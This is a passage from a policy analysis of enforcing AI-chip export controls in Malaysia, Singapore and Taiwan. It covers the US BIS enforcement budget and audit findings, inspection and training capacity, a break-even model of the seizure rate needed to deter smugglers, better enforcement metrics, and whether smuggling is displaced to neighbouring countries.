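The 2023 total is about 12 permits per working day. The monthly rate was 37% higher in the first nine months of 2024, before the chip rule added another kind of application.

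Malaysia approved only three transit permits in 2023, although Port Klang is one of the world's busiest container ports and much of its cargo is bound for other countries. The combined number of transit and transshipment permits had fallen by 91% since 2018. Companies may have switched to permits that cover many shipments, or strategic goods may have taken other routes. The numbers are also consistent with most forwarders never applying and nobody checking.

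The Secretariat's list of difficulties includes coordinating agencies, using customs data and keeping expertise when staff rotate between jobs. Rotation is a particular problem for chip cases because an officer needs time to learn to read a datasheet and calculate TPP, and may have moved to another post by the time a court needs a witness.

Inspecting crates shouldn't take many people. The invented airport in the earlier example needed 216 inspections a year. If each took two officers half a day, the total would be 216 working days, or roughly one person's year. Investigating the companies behind the crates takes much longer, as Singapore's 21-month-old server case shows. A government with money for five more people would probably do better to hire investigators and a chip specialist than five more inspectors.

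Enforcing chip controls also competes with other work. Malaysian customs collects taxes and looks for drugs and untaxed cigarettes, and a manager judged on revenue has little reason to spend officers' time on servers. But other work sometimes helps, as when Taiwan's coast guard came across the Keelung export declarations during a drug investigation.

### The US enforcement budget

BIS has grown quickly, but Congress has given it less than it asked for. The US fiscal year starts on 1 October, so fiscal 2026 ended this September.

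| | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 | Requested for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS in total | US$191 million | US$235 million | US$450 million |
| Its enforcement unit | US$87 million | US$122 million | US$301 million |
| Enforcement officials abroad | 12 | 25 | 65 |

The 2025 total comes from the comparison in Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version* (2025). For 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked for US$303 million and 830 positions in its *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025). Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027* reports that Congress approved US$235 million. President Trump signed the increase into law on 23 January 2026 (McPherson, 2026).

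Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026) that the enforcement unit had 299 positions and more cases and leads than it could handle. He asked for 669 positions. The House Appropriations Committee's bill would provide the full US$450 million, according to the committee's *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Bill Summary*. The Senate version would provide US$414.2 million, according to Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. Neither bill is law. A stopgap keeps most spending at 2026 levels until 11 December, and Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, may write the final version, according to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026).

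The table's figures of 12 and 25 officials abroad may not be comparable, so the number may not have doubled in a year. The 12 reported in Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) were export control officers, while Kessler's 25 were "enforcement officials", which could be a wider group. Kessler did not say how many were in Asia.

The Bureau of Industry and Security completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, and export control officers did about 88% of them, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. If there were 12 officers all year, each averaged about 135 checks, or more than two a week, in addition to travelling and writing reports. That leaves little time to choose servers at random and switch them on.

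More staff won't help if nobody follows up on the checks. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) examined 642 post-shipment checks on exports to China and Hong Kong from fiscal 2020 to 2024. It found 99 still open in BIS's records, including 23 that nobody had carried out. Specialists had also failed to put Chinese parties on a watch list after 13 checks with unsatisfactory results. BIS's case system can't alert supervisors to overdue checks, so they have to review each record by hand. BIS accepted the auditors' recommendations. An automatic reminder would cost far less than 40 more officers abroad and would make the officers' work more useful.

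The auditors also calculated that BIS checked 174 of about 1.79 million exports to China and Hong Kong in 2024, or roughly one in 10,000. This ratio makes coverage look worse than it is because the total includes all exports, most of which were probably ordinary goods. The share of controlled exports that BIS checked would be a more useful measure.

### Training and other outside help

The main US programme for training foreign customs and licensing officials is Export Control and Related Border Security (EXBS). The State Department's Office of Export Control Cooperation runs it, according to OMB's *Export Control and Related Border Security*. The White House budget office has released US$41.0 million to EXBS for work worldwide from one account of money available in fiscal 2025 and 2026, according to OpenOMB's *Nonproliferation, antiterrorism, demining, and related programs*. An explanation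 of the 2026 spending law published by the Senate Appropriations Committee gives US$870 million for the wider group of programmes but no separate figure for EXBS.

In July 2026 the State Department invited bids for a US$5.9 million project under EXBS. The winner will train officials to analyse trade data and build a phone app that helps frontline officers identify controlled goods, according to the department's *Data Analytics & AI to Counter Global Diversion* (2026). The app could help an officer who has opened a crate and found a model number, but the data training may matter more because officers first have to choose which crates to open.

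The World Customs Organization also trains officers to recognise strategic goods, and manufacturers can help identify particular machines. Supermicro can use a server's serial number to look up which chips it left the factory with and who bought it, so customs may not need to open it. Police should get a second opinion when the manufacturer's own staff are suspects, because the company then has an interest in the answer.

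Shared intelligence may be more useful than any training course. Abd Aziz described how Malaysia disrupted a weapons-proliferation network involving a crew boat, the *Safir Kish 4*. Officials started with shared intelligence, gathered more information, then invoked section 12 and carried out a search. That section's catch-all control also applies to AI chips, so the case shows that Malaysia can use it when someone supplies evidence of a weapons link.

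No public evaluation appears to show whether EXBS or World Customs Organization training has helped the three transit countries find more AI chips. The 2018 and 2020 customs exercises described earlier both revealed a shortage of quick expert advice, which is weak evidence that training alone hadn't fixed the problem. The State Department could test its phone app fairly cheaply by giving it to half the officers at an airport and asking all of them to identify the same machines.

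### How likely a seizure has to be

Suppose a smuggler pays for servers in advance, sells them in China at a margin *m* above what they cost, and loses only the goods if customs seizes them. If *p* is the chance of seizure, the smuggler breaks even when:

(1 − p) × (1 + m) = 1, so p = m ÷ (1 + m)

At a 50% margin the threshold is 33%. The smuggler in the earlier example pays US$6 million for twenty servers and sells them for US$9 million, so two shipments in three have to get through for the smuggler to break even.

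Real margins may be higher. If the Keelung group paid market value for its servers, the profit that prosecutors allege is a margin of 87%, which gives a break-even seizure rate of 47%. The authorities seized 56 of the 130 servers, or 43%, so on these figures the group would still have made a profit of about US$2.7 million before any legal penalty.

A penalty lowers the threshold. If *s* is the average penalty after a seizure, as a multiple of what the goods cost, then:

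p = m ÷ (1 + m + s)

| What the smuggler loses after a seizure | Threshold at a 50% margin | Threshold at an 87% margin |
|---|---|---|
| The goods only | 33% | 47% |
| The goods and Malaysia's maximum company fine, for a shipment like the one in June 2026 | 27% | 39% |
| The goods and a fine equal to their cost | 20% | 30% |
| The goods and a fine of three times their cost, the maximum for an individual's first offence under Singapore's strategic trade law if the goods are valuable | 11% | 18% |
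| The same fine, but paid after only one seizure in four | 22% | 33% |

The same formula can include prison if the sentence is given a dollar value. For a smuggler who would pay US$6 million to avoid a five-year sentence, certain imprisonment after the seizure of US$6 million of servers has the same effect on the threshold as a fine equal to the cost of the goods. If only one seizure in four leads to prison, the threshold at a 50% margin rises from 20% to 29%. The last row of the table shows the same effect for fines, so a transit country may gain more from convicting smugglers reliably than from raising its maximum penalties.

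The chance of seizure in Malaysia is probably far below any of these thresholds. If the roughly 816 chips seized at Kuala Lumpur airport were a third of the traffic, smugglers would have sent only about 2,450 chips through Malaysia in 2026. Nobody knows the true number, and customs counted three other cases, but Epoch's estimates of total smuggling reach hundreds of thousands of chips.

The formula leaves out the cost of freight, bribes and false papers, which cuts the margin. It also leaves out deposits, which favour the smuggler. If the Chinese buyer pays half the price in advance and can't get it back, the smuggler's threshold at a 50% margin doubles to 67%. Finally, the formula includes only the loss of the shipment, but a seizure that exposes the whole network costs the smugglers much more because they also lose their future profits.

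By similar arithmetic, a small chance of conviction can deter an employee. If the Supermicro manager with the alleged US$63,000 bonus valued the career and freedom lost through a conviction at US$1 million, the expected loss would exceed the bonus once the chance of conviction rose above about 6%. An owner can replace one corrupt manager, but will have trouble if nobody at the manufacturer is willing to take the risk.

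US officials want higher fines. In *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, Peters (2026) said the current maximum is too low. That maximum is twice the value of the transaction or about US$374,000, whichever is higher. He compared it with roughly US$1.2 million for each breach of the arms export rules. The comparison makes sense for small shipments but not for AI servers, because the current maximum already exceeds US$1.2 million for any transaction worth more than US$600,000, the price of two H100 servers.

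### Why seizure and arrest counts mislead

The number of seizures depends on both how many shipments smugglers send and what share of them officers catch. If smugglers send 100 shipments and officers catch 5%, officers make five seizures. Ten seizures the following year could mean that officers caught twice the share or that smugglers sent twice as many shipments. A fall to two might mean that smugglers were giving up, or that they had found a freight forwarder that nobody inspects.

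BIS reports that indictments rose from 112 in 2024 to 162 in 2025, and penalties from about US$16 million to US$324 million. Neither increase is a good measure of AI chip enforcement. The convictions BIS lists for fiscal 2025 include ones for a heroin and fentanyl conspiracy that involved drones, gun smuggling to Mexico and false papers for stolen vehicles. One case, against the chip-design software company Cadence, accounts for US$95 million of the US$108 million in administrative penalties for 2025.

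Peters also told Congress that BIS brings in far more in fines, forfeitures and restitution than it costs. That may help BIS win a budget, but revenue is a bad target for an enforcement agency. Staff who had to maximise it would have a reason to neglect smugglers, because a shell company that has sent servers to Shenzhen usually can't pay the kind of large fine that an established company like Cadence can.

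### Better measures

The results of random inspections don't depend on how well officers choose what to open. If officers open *n* consignments at random and find nothing, they can be about 95% confident that the illicit share of all consignments is below 3 ÷ *n*. In the airport example, one consignment in 500 was illicit, so officers would need 1,500 inspections that found nothing to rule out a rate that high. They would need far fewer if they sampled only outbound crates heavy enough to hold an AI server, but they would miss servers that smugglers had taken apart.

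Customs could also send misdescribed crates through the airport without warning the officers on duty, and count how many the officers stop. If they stopped 5 out of 20, the detection rate would be about 25%, though with so few tests the true rate could be from 9% to 49%. Officials could then use the detection rate to estimate the total number of smuggled shipments. Malaysian customs had counted five real cases by October 2026, which would imply about 20 smuggled shipments at a 25% detection rate and 100 at a 5% rate.

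A third method is to compare the chips a country has imported, minus lawful exports and scrapped machines, with those installed there. For Megaspeed, the reported gap is about 37% of the processors it imported. Malaysia can't yet do this nationally because, as The Straits Times reported, its trade minister doesn't know who imports the chips. The ministry routinely visits data centres, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*, so it could start by comparing the importers' records at those sites with the chips its staff find there.

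Analysts can use prices in China to judge whether smuggling has become harder. If an H100 server costs 50% more there than in Singapore one year and 90% more the next, smugglers may be facing higher costs or greater risks. But the gap also widens when Chinese demand grows and narrows when the United States licenses more sales. Analysts would need prices for the same model over time, but the Keelung estimate covers only one alleged case.

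Court records are easier to get. They show how long prosecutors took to bring charges and how many cases ended in conviction.

| | Malaysia | Singapore | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results of random inspections | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| Can officials compare imports with installed chips? | Not yet | Yes for data centres in Singapore, but not for servers sent abroad | Not known |
| Time from first seizure or raid to first charges | More than six months, unless officials have kept charges secret | One day | About three months |
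| Convictions in the main chip cases | None reported | None; five people and six companies charged | None; eight people charged over the servers |

Singapore's one-day figure is less impressive than it looks because its police had investigated before the raids, and Singapore law generally requires them to bring an arrested person before a magistrate within 48 hours. Taiwan's prosecutors also had a deadline, since a suspect there can spend no more than four months in detention before indictment. Malaysian officials had reported no arrests by late October, so no such deadline applied. A fairer comparison would measure the time from the first tip to the verdict, but there are no verdicts yet.

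On this evidence, Malaysia has the best record of stopping shipments at the border, and Singapore and Taiwan are ahead in bringing charges. It is too early to rank them overall. A high conviction rate could be misleading, because prosecutors can achieve one by dropping every difficult case.

### Whether smuggling just moves elsewhere

If Malaysia becomes harder to use, smugglers can send servers through Thailand, Vietnam or India instead. On this argument, the country with the weakest enforcement determines how many chips reach China, and other countries' spending on inspections is wasted. Smugglers can reuse the same methods in different countries. *Four DOJ Cases Trace Nvidia Chip Smuggling to China* (Dennis, 2026) finds that four US cases all involved a front company, false paperwork and a stop in Southeast Asia. The Keelung group allegedly used Indonesia, Japan and Hong Kong within a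 few months.

The reply is that moving to a new route costs smugglers money, which makes them easier to deter in the next country. A new route requires another front company, another forwarder and often a false lease. It may also take longer, and a US$6 million shipment of servers that loses 30% of its value in a year loses about US$150,000 a month.

If the change of route costs US$600,000 in all, the smuggler spends US$6.6 million to earn US$9 million, and the threshold falls from 33% to 27%. Two such moves would lower it to 20%. At an 87% margin, two moves would lower it only from 47% to 36%, so displacement costs do less to stop the most profitable trade.

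Smugglers also need a country where large server orders are common. A front company in Johor can order 500 AI servers without attracting much attention because Malaysia has dozens of real data centres, but the same order from Laos would make a supplier or a BIS official suspicious. Smuggling is therefore most likely to move to countries with large and growing computing industries, such as India and Vietnam, and the United States could post some of its additional officers there before that happens.

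The Malaysian seizures are some evidence that moving is harder than the argument implies. Malaysia had required permits for almost a year before the June 2026 shipment, and customs suspects that the same network was still using the airport in October. The network may have had staff or contacts there that it couldn't easily replace. Or it may have thought the risk too small to justify moving, in which case displacement would start only when Malaysia's enforcement improved.

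Governments could detect displacement by watching trade across the region. If Malaysia lists AI chips as strategic goods and the value of servers sent to Vietnam then doubles without a matching rise in data-centre construction there, some of the smuggling has probably moved to Vietnam. If the price gap in China also widens, the new route probably costs smugglers more.
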